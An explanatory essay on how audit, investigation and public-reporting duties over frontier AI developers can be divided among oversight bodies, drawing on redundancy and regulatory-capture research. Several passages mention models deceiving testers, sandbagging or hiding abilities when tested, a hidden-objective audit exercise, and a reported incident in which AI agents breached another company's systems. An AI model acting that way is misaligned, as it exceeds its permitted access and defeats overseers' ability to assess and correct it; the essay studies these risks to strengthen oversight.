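# Dividing audit, investigation and reporting duties among several oversight bodies for AI developers

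## The three duties and the bodies that carry them out

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer with little human help. Many institutions now check what these companies do, including auditors the companies hire, government testing centres, state attorneys general and legislative committees. An oversight body is an outside institution with a recognised role in checking developers, and its mandate is the set of subjects and organisations it may examine. Most of the work falls under one of three duties: audit, investigation and public reporting.

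Laws usually define frontier developers by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), revenue or spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by capability instead. A system is frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and its developer is whoever trained it or significantly extended what it can do. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under this definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. One reason to cover the whole organisation is that a model can do harm without ever going on sale, for instance if someone steals a copy.

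### Why public information falls short

Anyone can test a released model and read the safety policies and system cards (descriptions of a model's abilities and risks) that developers publish. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why outsiders need more than this. A developer may reserve its most dangerous systems for internal use or selected customers, so tests of the public product miss them. It may also be right to withhold details, since explaining how a safeguard works helps people who want to break it. Systems are becoming so complex that their final output reveals little about how they produced it. A capable model might also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

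Outsiders also lack computing power and experts. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 percent of AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work. The paper's point about internal systems still holds, because outsiders cannot test a model that the company has never mentioned.

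### What sets the duties apart

The duties differ in what starts the work, what standard applies, what powers the work needs, what it produces and who receives the result.

An audit is a planned examination of an organisation against stated criteria, ending in an opinion. It takes place because a schedule, contract or statute requires it, and can begin without any suspicion of wrongdoing. *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, sets the rules for audits of American government programmes. These rules do not automatically bind auditors of AI companies, but their terms are well suited to that work. Under GAO's *Requirements* for evidence and findings, a finding has up to four parts: the criteria (what ought to be the case), the condition (what is the case), the cause of the difference, and its effect.

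Audits vary in how much confidence a reader can place in their results. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (generally accepted government auditing standards) describes three levels of checking for matters other than financial statements. An examination gives reasonable assurance and ends in an opinion. A review gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor carries out a fixed list of steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A developer that announces an "independent audit" could mean something close to any of these.

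Auditors work mostly by consent. Their access comes from a contract, or from a law that obliges the organisation to open its records. Under GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, auditors should document any restrictions on their access and how those restrictions affect their conclusions. They give their opinion to whoever commissioned the work and to the organisation's managers and board, and in the public sector often to legislators too.

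People use "audit" for two different exercises. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what its own rules or the law require. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether those rules, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Government auditors make the same distinction when they assess internal controls, the procedures an organisation uses to meet its objectives. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* treats a control as deficient if its design cannot meet the objective, even when staff carry it out exactly as designed. A developer could therefore pass a compliance audit every year with a policy too weak to keep risk acceptably low.

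An investigation is an inquiry, started by an event or suspicion, into what happened and who or what caused it. US inspectors general, who are independent officials inside government agencies, follow the *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025), published by their coordinating council, CIGIE. They must respond to every complaint by opening an inquiry, referring the matter to another authority, or taking no further action. Once a case is open, the investigator works out which law or rule someone may have broken and what an accuser would have to prove. The investigator uses these to assess particular conduct, whereas an auditor's criteria describe how an organisation should run.

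The methods are also more intrusive. CIGIE lists interviews with suspects, surveillance, undercover operations and subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence or testify). A person under suspicion has little reason to help, so investigators often need compulsory power, the legal authority to force someone to produce documents, testify or admit inspectors. They must also record who has held each piece of evidence, so that a court will accept it. They report the facts, including any that favour the suspect. The report may go to prosecutors, or to managers who can discipline staff and fix weaknesses.

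A public report is a published account of findings, often with sensitive parts removed. A legal deadline, an incident, or the end of an audit or investigation may prompt one. The writer has to get the facts right and judge what can be published without exposing trade secrets, helping attackers or harming a court case. The writer needs the right to publish, which an assessor under a confidential contract may not have, and access to the facts, whether first-hand or through another body. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. They found that practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this, with system cards often omitting methods and some not naming the outside evaluators.

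### Evaluation, supervision and enforcement

Model evaluation means setting a model tasks and measuring what it does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. An auditor may use the results as evidence, but cannot tell from them alone whether the company guards its models against theft or whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for organisations as well as models, but the narrower sense distinguishes testing a model from auditing a company.

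Supervision is continuous contact between a company and officials who have discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to banking. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff and ask for changes. They can begin with informal advice and move to formal penalties if the advice fails. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors some reports daily. A supervisor is more likely than an auditor to catch trouble that develops quickly, because an auditor leaves after forming an opinion and can miss what happens between visits.

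Supervision carries a higher risk of capture, which is when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Supervisors spend years among the people they watch, and those people can often offer them better-paid jobs. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for fields where no other approach can achieve the aim, and Wills thinks frontier AI is one of them.

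Enforcement means imposing consequences, such as a fine, a court order or a ban on releasing a model. One institution may both investigate and enforce, but making a finding and imposing a penalty are separate acts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed in September 2026, provides for checks but not enforcement. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports. The accord carries no penalties, designates no federal agency to supervise compliance, and leaves the company to remedy any failure an auditor finds.

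Hatheway goes a little far in arguing that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues cite voluntary tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute that found safety problems, which developers then dealt with before release. But those developers chose to act, and oversight is harder when a developer would prefer not to.

### Three hypothetical cases

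Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy that, before each release, staff will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and a senior committee will approve the results. Once a year, an auditor asks for the test records and approvals for that year's six releases. Five are in order, but the committee signed the sixth approval two days after the release. The criterion is the promise, and the condition is the late signature. The cause may be a rushed launch, and the effect is that customers used an unapproved model for two days. This is a compliance audit, which an auditor can carry out without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. If the auditor had asked whether the tests were hard enough to catch a dangerous model, it would have been an adequacy assessment.

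Suppose a security engineer notices that someone has copied an unreleased model to an outside server. The company first needs to know who copied the files, how, and where they went. An investigator secures the access logs before anyone can alter them, interviews the people who had access to the model, and may need a subpoena to get records from the firm that rents out the server. If the evidence points to a crime, it goes to a prosecutor. The developer may also be legally required to report the theft as a critical safety incident, though definitions of that term vary. An audit of the company's security could follow as separate work with its own criteria.

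Audit and investigation are harder to separate when a tester finds signs of misconduct during a routine audit. Suppose the tester repeats some of the developer's own evaluations and finds that a model the company rated as low-risk can break into a well-defended network. This evaluation result supports an audit finding that the rating was wrong. It is too urgent to save for the annual report, but a dangerous capability is not in itself misconduct. Then the tester comes across a message suggesting that staff saw the same result months ago and left it out of a report to a regulator. Someone now also has to find out who knew about the result and who decided to leave it out, and the employees who have been helping the auditor may be witnesses or suspects.

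Under GAO's standards, a government auditor who sees signs of fraud that matters to the audit must extend the work far enough to judge whether fraud is likely and how it affects the findings. The courts decide whether the act was fraud. If the suspected fraud lies outside the audit's objectives, the auditor may open separate work or refer the matter to a body with power to act on it. Some laws require auditors to alert investigators before doing anything more, and GAO adds that auditors may have to pause or withdraw to avoid interfering with an investigation. They may also limit their public report to facts that would not compromise the case.

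Auditors hired by AI developers have no established rules of this kind. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts for these assessments as custom and rarely visible to the public. Unless a law covers these questions, the contract has to specify in advance whom the auditor may tell, how soon, and whether the developer can object.

### Who does what

Proposals differ widely on who should hold these duties. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five from the United States. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave most tasks to the company's own teams. A plan published that year by three civil society groups divided them among federal agencies, Congress, developers and independent auditors. The table shows which duties each kind of body usually holds.

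| Body | Usual duty | Who mainly receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor (company staff who check other departments) | Audit | Management and the board |
| Hired auditor (outside organisation under contract) | Audit, often with model evaluation | The company, sometimes the public |
| Licensed verifier, or independent verification organization (private body with government approval) | Audit | The company and the approving authority |
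| Regulator | Supervision, investigation and enforcement | The company, courts and, in part, the public |
| Attorney general (a government's chief legal officer) | Investigation and enforcement | A court |
| Inspector general | Audit and investigation of one agency's programmes | The agency's head and the legislature |
| Legislative committee | Investigation and public reporting | The legislature and the public |
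| Legislative audit office, such as GAO | Audit and public reporting on government programmes | The legislature and the public |

An internal auditor works for the company and so is not strictly an oversight body, though outside auditors often build on internal auditors' work. Inspectors general and legislative audit offices mainly examine government itself. A private developer may come under their review only through a contract or a grant.

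### Overlap, gap and conflict

In November 2026, several of these bodies were involved with one company, OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its AI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI then announced that four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would get deep access to its internal models and systems.

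Oversight bodies overlap when two or more of them may act on the same matter. For example, METR's task includes assessing how OpenAI monitors its models, and a state lawyer pursuing a loss-of-control case could well want records from the same monitoring systems. Overlap may waste effort or provide a useful second look. Government auditors can reduce the waste by relying on one another's work, but GAO requires them to first check the other auditors' independence, qualifications and the quality of their work.

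A gap exists where no body has the authority to act. According to Brundage and colleagues, the frontier AI laws of California and New York leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor working only from those laws would have no criterion for assessing such harms. An attorney general might still be able to address them under consumer protection law, so establishing that a gap exists requires comparing the mandates of all the bodies. A similar gap arises when a body has the mandate to act but cannot obtain the evidence.

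Oversight bodies conflict when one body's action damages another's. An auditor who asks an engineer about missing logs may alert a suspect before investigators have secured the engineer's laptop. An investigation can also harm an evaluation. GAO treats testimony as more reliable when people can speak freely, and engineers who expect their words to be used in court may tell an evaluator less. The usual precaution is deconfliction, which means checking with other bodies before acting. GAO has auditors ask an organisation's management whether any relevant investigation or lawsuit is under way. Management can only disclose the ones it knows about, so an auditor who wants to avoid disrupting a confidential inquiry has to ask the investigators directly.

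## Whether several overseers are safer than one

Lawmakers often give several government bodies overlapping powers, despite overlap's reputation for waste. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on how US agencies make policy together, cites a count in which the average law gave powers to almost three executive agencies. One argument for overlap is that it makes oversight safer. Any overseer, however able its staff, will sometimes miss a serious fault, but different overseers will not always miss the same ones. Several should therefore catch more faults than one would, provided that each works as hard as it would alone and somebody acts when any of them raises a warning. Engineers and political scientists have challenged every step of this argument.

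### The case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a pilot who made a safe emergency landing despite a rudder problem by compensating with other features of the aircraft. According to Landau, an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

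Many administrators at the time wanted organisations with no duplicate parts, but such organisations work only if every part works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that quotes Landau at length, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step works 99 percent of the time. The whole process succeeds only about 37 percent of the time.

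Landau borrowed the remedy from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's method was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave, so that the system could be more reliable than any of its parts (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*).

Suppose each overseer has a 0.2 probability of missing a particular fault in a developer's safeguards. If their failures are independent, the probability that two overseers both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that three all miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008. Each extra overseer costs about as much as the last but divides the remaining risk by five. This is what Landau meant by saying that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability.

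The 0.008 figure holds only if someone acts on a single warning. If a regulator waits until two of the three overseers agree, a fault gets through whenever at least two miss it, and the probability of that is 0.104. But acting on every lone warning also means acting on false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound models, about 14 percent of sound models will face at least one objection.

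Landau also argues, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. The blog gives the example of the US Defense Department, which it says paid over $400 million per rocket launch on average and learned that this was too much only when it could compare that price with SpaceX's offer of under $100 million. Similarly, if two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon, at least one of them is wrong and both have reason to check their work, whereas a lone evaluator who made a mistake would have no second result to compare with its own.

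### Separation as a defence against capture

The discussion so far has assumed that overseers are honest but fallible. Several overseers may also be harder to corrupt than one. The simplest reason is that an interest group has to spend more to capture several agencies than to capture one, as Gersen (2011) says in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of theories about how legislatures structure the bureaucracy.

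*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) presents a mathematical model of self-interested regulators who may offer a firm a corrupt side deal, such as keeping quiet about something in return for a favour. In the model, dividing the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can leave each with less discretion to abuse. Competition between them then makes collusion easier to prevent and society better off. The result holds when the regulators make "safe" offers, meaning ones the firm would accept whatever its characteristics.

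In this model, the protection comes from dividing the work rather than duplicating it. A legislature could gain some protection against capture by giving model evaluation to one body and incident investigation to another. But if the evaluators made an honest mistake, nobody else would be there to catch it.

Brundage and colleagues worry about concentrated power as well as corruption. Governments will already regulate AI developers, enforce the law against them and set national security policy. If they also did most of the auditing, they would hold a great deal of power over AI oversight. The paper therefore favours private auditors working under public supervision, partly because private and public institutions have different incentives, expertise and ways of failing. This is a good reason to mix the two, but the mix works only if the auditors are independent of the companies as well as of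 the state. The paper reports that evaluators currently depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so a company could capture several auditors at once by controlling their access.

### Failures with a shared cause

Downer uses a 1982 incident to show how backups can fail together when they are not independent. In June of that year, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, which clogged all four engines and shut them down. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had dropped below the ash cloud.

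Identical designs can also fail together. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because both met a number too large for them to handle. Shared maintenance can have the same effect. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same crew serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each.

Adding overseers helps much less when their misses share a cause. Suppose each of three overseers misses 20 percent of faults, and 30 percent of those misses come from a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause alone hides a fault with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Each overseer misses a fault for separate reasons with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so all three miss it this way with probability 0.14³, or about 0.003. The total probability that all three miss a fault is about 0.063, nearly eight times the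 0.008 for three fully independent overseers.

| Number of overseers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

A second overseer is still well worth having, but a fourth adds almost nothing, and adding more could never bring the risk of missing a fault below 6 percent. Making the existing overseers less alike would be better than adding more. If the shared part of the misses fell from 30 to 15 percent, three overseers would miss about 3.5 percent of faults.

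These inputs are invented for illustration. Overseers of AI developers rely on much of the same information, expertise and equipment, so the shared part could well be larger than 30 percent for them.

Overseers get most of their information from the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Developers could also strongly influence the timing and scope of any assessment that used internal information. If staff leave a failed test out of the company's records, a hired auditor, a state regulator and a legislative committee may all read the same incomplete file. The four evaluators that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 are separate organisations, but all depend on OpenAI for their view of its internal systems.

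The experts come from a small community. Staff from three of those four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. This is not improper, and listed authors did not have to endorse every claim, but people who read and write the same papers are likely to look for the same dangers. Downer argues similarly that separate teams of engineers with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs when given a problem described in similar terms.

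Evaluators may also use the same tests. Brundage and colleagues list contamination among the weaknesses of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), since a model may have seen the questions during training. A model that has seen a safety benchmark could look safer than it is to everyone who uses that benchmark. A model that recognises when it is being tested and hides an ability could fool several testers in the same way. Most current assessments concentrate on what models can do, so hiring more assessors of the same kind would leave a company's safety culture largely unexamined.

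Engineers try to keep backups from failing in the same way by giving each a different kind of input, which they call functional diversity. Downer's example is US Navy navigators, who fix a ship's position from satellite data and then check it against landmarks. For an AI developer, one body could test the model, another could inspect access logs and records of decisions, and a third could collect complaints from staff and customers. A falsified test record might fool the body that reads the records, but the body that runs its own tests might notice. The bodies' failures would still not be fully independent. In the experiments Downer cites, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than would be expected if their failures were independent.

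### Relying on the other overseer

The calculations also treat each overseer's diligence as fixed, although people may check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One cause he identified was social shirking, in which each person expects the others to do the work.

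In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) recalculated Sagan's example under different assumptions. In the original example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 percent effective, three are slightly worse, five are only 56 percent effective, and six are useless. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force reaches about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a cut of 5 percent, five guards are over 99 percent effective. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right.

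Bunn also gave reasons why having more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, but they might fight if their force were larger. An overseer might likewise be more willing to criticise a powerful company if another body was likely to confirm the finding.

Shirking is also a problem for whoever sets up the overseers. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a political leader who decides how many agencies to assign to a task, knowing that they will choose their own policies or levels of effort. Using several agencies helps when their aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. A legislature should therefore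 be more willing to duplicate an overseer it distrusts than one it has good reason to think is committed. Ting also found that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

Three overseers can do worse than one if each shirks enough. Suppose a single diligent overseer misses 20 percent of faults. Three independent overseers would together miss more than that only if each one's miss rate rose above about 58.5 percent (the cube root of 0.2). If 30 percent of their misses had a shared cause, the break-even rate would fall to about 51 percent.

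Three overseers therefore become worse than one, as Sagan warns, only if shirking is fairly extreme. They could easily stop being worth the money with less shirking than that. If each missed 40 percent of faults and 30 percent of those misses had a shared cause, the three together would miss about 14 percent, a modest improvement on a single overseer's 20 percent for roughly three times the cost.

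Redundancy can also encourage other people to take more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. For example, a developer might release a more dangerous model because three auditors have looked at it. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Shared errors made the system backfire, and shirking wasted resources and made the shared errors more harmful. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system much more exposed to shared errors.

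Bunn suggested addressing the lack of data by using the mock attacks that US nuclear plants already stage to test their guards. The results could show how guard forces of different sizes perform. A regulator could similarly test AI overseers by planting known flaws in a test model or a set of records. It could count how many flaws each overseer found when working alone and when it knew others were looking, and how often they all missed the same ones.

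### Shopping, cost and blame

Having several auditors is dangerous if the developer can choose which opinion to publish. Suppose it hires three, each with an independent 0.2 chance of missing a fault, and publishes only the most favourable report. The fault stays hidden if any one of them misses it, so the probability is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The public would be better off with one auditor whose opinion the company had to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from seeking out favourable auditors. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they engage, including any dismissed before reporting, would also help.

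Developers could also seek out the most lenient regulator. Gersen notes that agencies administering the same statute may interpret it differently, and does not find this troubling in itself, since a word can sensibly mean different things in different fields. It is more troubling when a developer can choose which agency to answer to. Two state agencies could reasonably disagree about what counts as a critical safety incident, but a developer should not be able to satisfy both by reporting only to the more lenient one.

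An extra overseer can bring new dangers too. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent with two engines and about 3.9 percent with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Similarly, each evaluator with a copy of an unreleased model, or deep access to one, creates another opportunity for someone to steal it. This is a reason to limit how many bodies have the deepest access, even if many test the public version.

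Having several overseers also burdens the company. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundancy among government bodies raised contractors' compliance costs, though not linearly. Infrastructure contractors differ greatly from AI laboratories, but both have to give several officials similar information in different forms. At an AI developer, this also takes up the time of the few engineers who can answer the questions, who may also be the ones who fix the faults.

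Blame is harder to assign when several bodies share a task. If three overseers all approved a model that later caused a disaster, each could say that it had relied on the others. Gersen explains that this weakens control because a legislature often sees only the joint result and cannot tell which agency to reward or punish. Citizens may not know where to complain. But Foarta (2022) argues in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* that giving the same policy to several agencies of different ability can help voters hold politicians to account. The two views are compatible, because voters may be able to judge the politicians who run a system even if they cannot tell which agency failed.

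Unclear boundaries can also leave a gap, which Gersen calls underlap. Gersen observes that doubt about whether two agencies both have authority is close to doubt about whether either does. A legislature might leave the boundary vague on purpose, hoping the agencies will compete to build expertise and win jurisdiction. That would be risky with frontier AI, since an agency might just as easily wait for the other to act.

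In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that merging the agencies would not settle these problems. They contend that overlapping and fragmented powers are pervasive and stubborn, and that lawmakers and agencies would do better to manage them with tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, and joint policymaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) drew on their study in recommending joint rulemaking, agreements and consultation. However, Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws requiring coordination may blur lines of accountability within the executive branch and insulate agencies from the president.

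A coordinator can also become a weak point. In the 1989 Kegworth air crash, investigators think faulty wiring in the warning system led a pilot to shut down the wrong engine, so a working backup was no use. If every overseer sends its warnings to one office and that office misjudges them, having several overseers makes little difference. Each overseer should therefore be able to take an unanswered warning to somebody else.

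### Which duties to duplicate

Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism* that people debating overlapping authority neglect to ask which government function the authorities share. This question is also useful for AI oversight, because a second body can help with one duty and hinder another.

Duplicating model evaluations is very useful. A second team can repeat or vary the tests without interfering with the first team's work, and a single convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability is valuable no matter who finds it. Adequacy assessments are also worth duplicating, because competent people can disagree about whether a safety policy would keep risk acceptably low, and a second opinion shows how much the answer depends on the assessor. The second team should choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions before seeing the first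 team's, since otherwise the two are likely to share mistakes.

A second overseer adds less to a compliance audit. Whether a committee signed an approval before release is a question of fact, and a second full audit would mostly involve reading the same papers. It would be cheaper for the second body to recheck a sample and compare the records with the computer systems they describe.

Each incident investigation needs one lead body with priority over the others, because rival teams could damage one another's inquiries, perhaps irreversibly. Other bodies can still pass what they know to the lead. If the lead body's own conduct is in question, for example because it approved the safeguard that failed, someone else should investigate.

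One body should receive incident reports so that it can spot patterns across companies and pass copies to other bodies. The decision to stop a release should also belong to one body. Several overseers may recommend stopping it, but the company has to know whose order to obey and the legislature has to know who made the decision. One named body should also have to answer every serious warning, including those that only one overseer supports. Several bodies can report publicly on an incident. One should establish the basic facts, but each overseer should remain free to publish its own conclusions and disagreements.

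Whether one body should hold several of these duties depends on that body's preferences, according to Ting's *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002). If an agency would do less of every task than the legislature would like, combining the tasks can help, because the legislature can reserve the largest reward for doing all of them well. If the agency favours one task too strongly, it may spend the other's budget on it, so the legislature should separate them. For example, a technical centre whose staff much prefer testing models to interviewing witnesses should probably not run investigations from the same budget as its testing.

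Continuous supervision is the hardest duty to assign. Two teams of supervisors could give a developer contradictory instructions, which favours having a single team. But as *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges, supervisors hold real power, at times with limited accountability. A second body should therefore audit the supervisor and gather some evidence directly from the developer, so that it does not depend entirely on the supervisor's files.

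## What an audit of an AI developer covers, layer by layer

An auditor of a frontier developer can examine the model, the safeguards around it, the company's decisions and security, and its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. For example, it may commit the company to stronger security once a model can help with cyberattacks. A good result in one of these layers is weak evidence about the others.

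*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits into model, system and governance levels. The table adds the framework as a further layer because auditors can judge the framework itself as well as use it to judge the company.

| Layer | Criteria | Main evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Limits on dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour | Capability tests, including repeats of the company's own | Generous use of the model; for harder questions, versions without safeguards and a view of its internal activity |
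| Safeguards | How reliably filters must block harmful requests, and how quickly staff must respond | Simulated attacks, filter settings, monitoring logs | The power to switch safeguards on and off, and a view of the live system |
| Decisions and security | Release rules, assigned responsibilities, security standards | Minutes, approvals, access logs, interviews | Unredacted records and staff from several departments |
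| Safety framework | Its own promises (compliance) or outside standards of acceptable risk (adequacy) | The text and evidence from the other layers | The full text, plus whatever access the other layers require |

### The model and its safeguards

A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks the ability, because the tester didn't try hard enough to draw it out, or because the model held back. Deeper access helps auditors tell these explanations apart. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with access to a model's training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it prompts did not.

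Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models came from access to one layer of internal activity, and access to more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

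An auditor should therefore ask for the access that suits the question. The experiments do not show how much access an audit of a frontier model needs, since two of the three used small, specially trained models. But the access companies grant can be very narrow. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

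Auditors need to test safeguards separately from the model because safeguards can make a dangerous model fairly safe, or fail to contain one that looked harmless. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help if it can use several tools in sequence. Relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool can also change the risk, even if the model stays the same, so auditors have to check that the system they tested matches the one customers use.

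Auditors of safeguards can borrow established methods from cybersecurity. Gomez and colleagues give the example that an audit might find a company routinely deletes conversation logs before anyone can use them to investigate an incident. Such an audit can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but auditors also need results from tests of the model to know how often jailbreaks succeed.

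### Decisions, security and staff

Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examining a company's decisions read the unredacted board minutes for any release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. They also suggest asking staff for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If staff cannot find one after several years under the framework, either the company never faced a hard case or the framework has little influence.

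An auditor who reads only a company's paperwork can miss bad practice. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but its staff failed to patch known security weaknesses and attackers exploited them. An auditor could check the paperwork for an AI model's release by comparing digital fingerprints of the model that passed the safety tests and the model on sale, to confirm that they are the same.

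Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a company as if it represented the whole. A developer may run dozens of models, including research versions and internal tools with broad permissions, so an audit of its best-known product can miss the riskiest one. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

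Computing records can help an auditor find models that nobody mentioned. If a company has used far more computing power than its declared projects require, someone has to explain the difference. This accounting is technically difficult, and in shorter audits the auditor will probably have to rely on the company's own totals.

Staff may also follow a procedure without understanding what they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors applying that standard check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the work.

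Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. If nobody can explain its design and behaviour, the affected work would stop until somebody can. Staff would not have to explain aspects of a model that nobody in the field understands. Bodkin and colleagues measured the decline in human review in open-source projects, which is only indirect evidence about private laboratories. They also quote staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who describe losing track of their own work.

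### Following a framework and having a good one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how such an assessment could work. They call it a review because it tests companies' voluntary promises.

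Homewood and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence, each closer than the last to what happens in practice. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how a company intends to operate. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documents, shows how the company carries out those intentions. Operational information, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information comes directly from the models, code and monitoring systems.

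An auditor can check the developer's compliance with the framework's text directly, turn each promise into specific controls, or turn the promises into processes and grade how mature each one is. Controls are the easiest to check. "We will apply appropriate safeguards before release" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test whether a named manager approved a specified filter before the release date. Whoever writes the controls also decides how demanding a vague promise is, so a company that writes its own can make the audit easier to pass.

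Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test every model for cyberattack and biological-weapon abilities before public release, and a safety committee to approve the results. An auditor examines the year's four releases and confirms that staff ran every test and the committee approved every result in time, so the developer passes its compliance audit with no findings.

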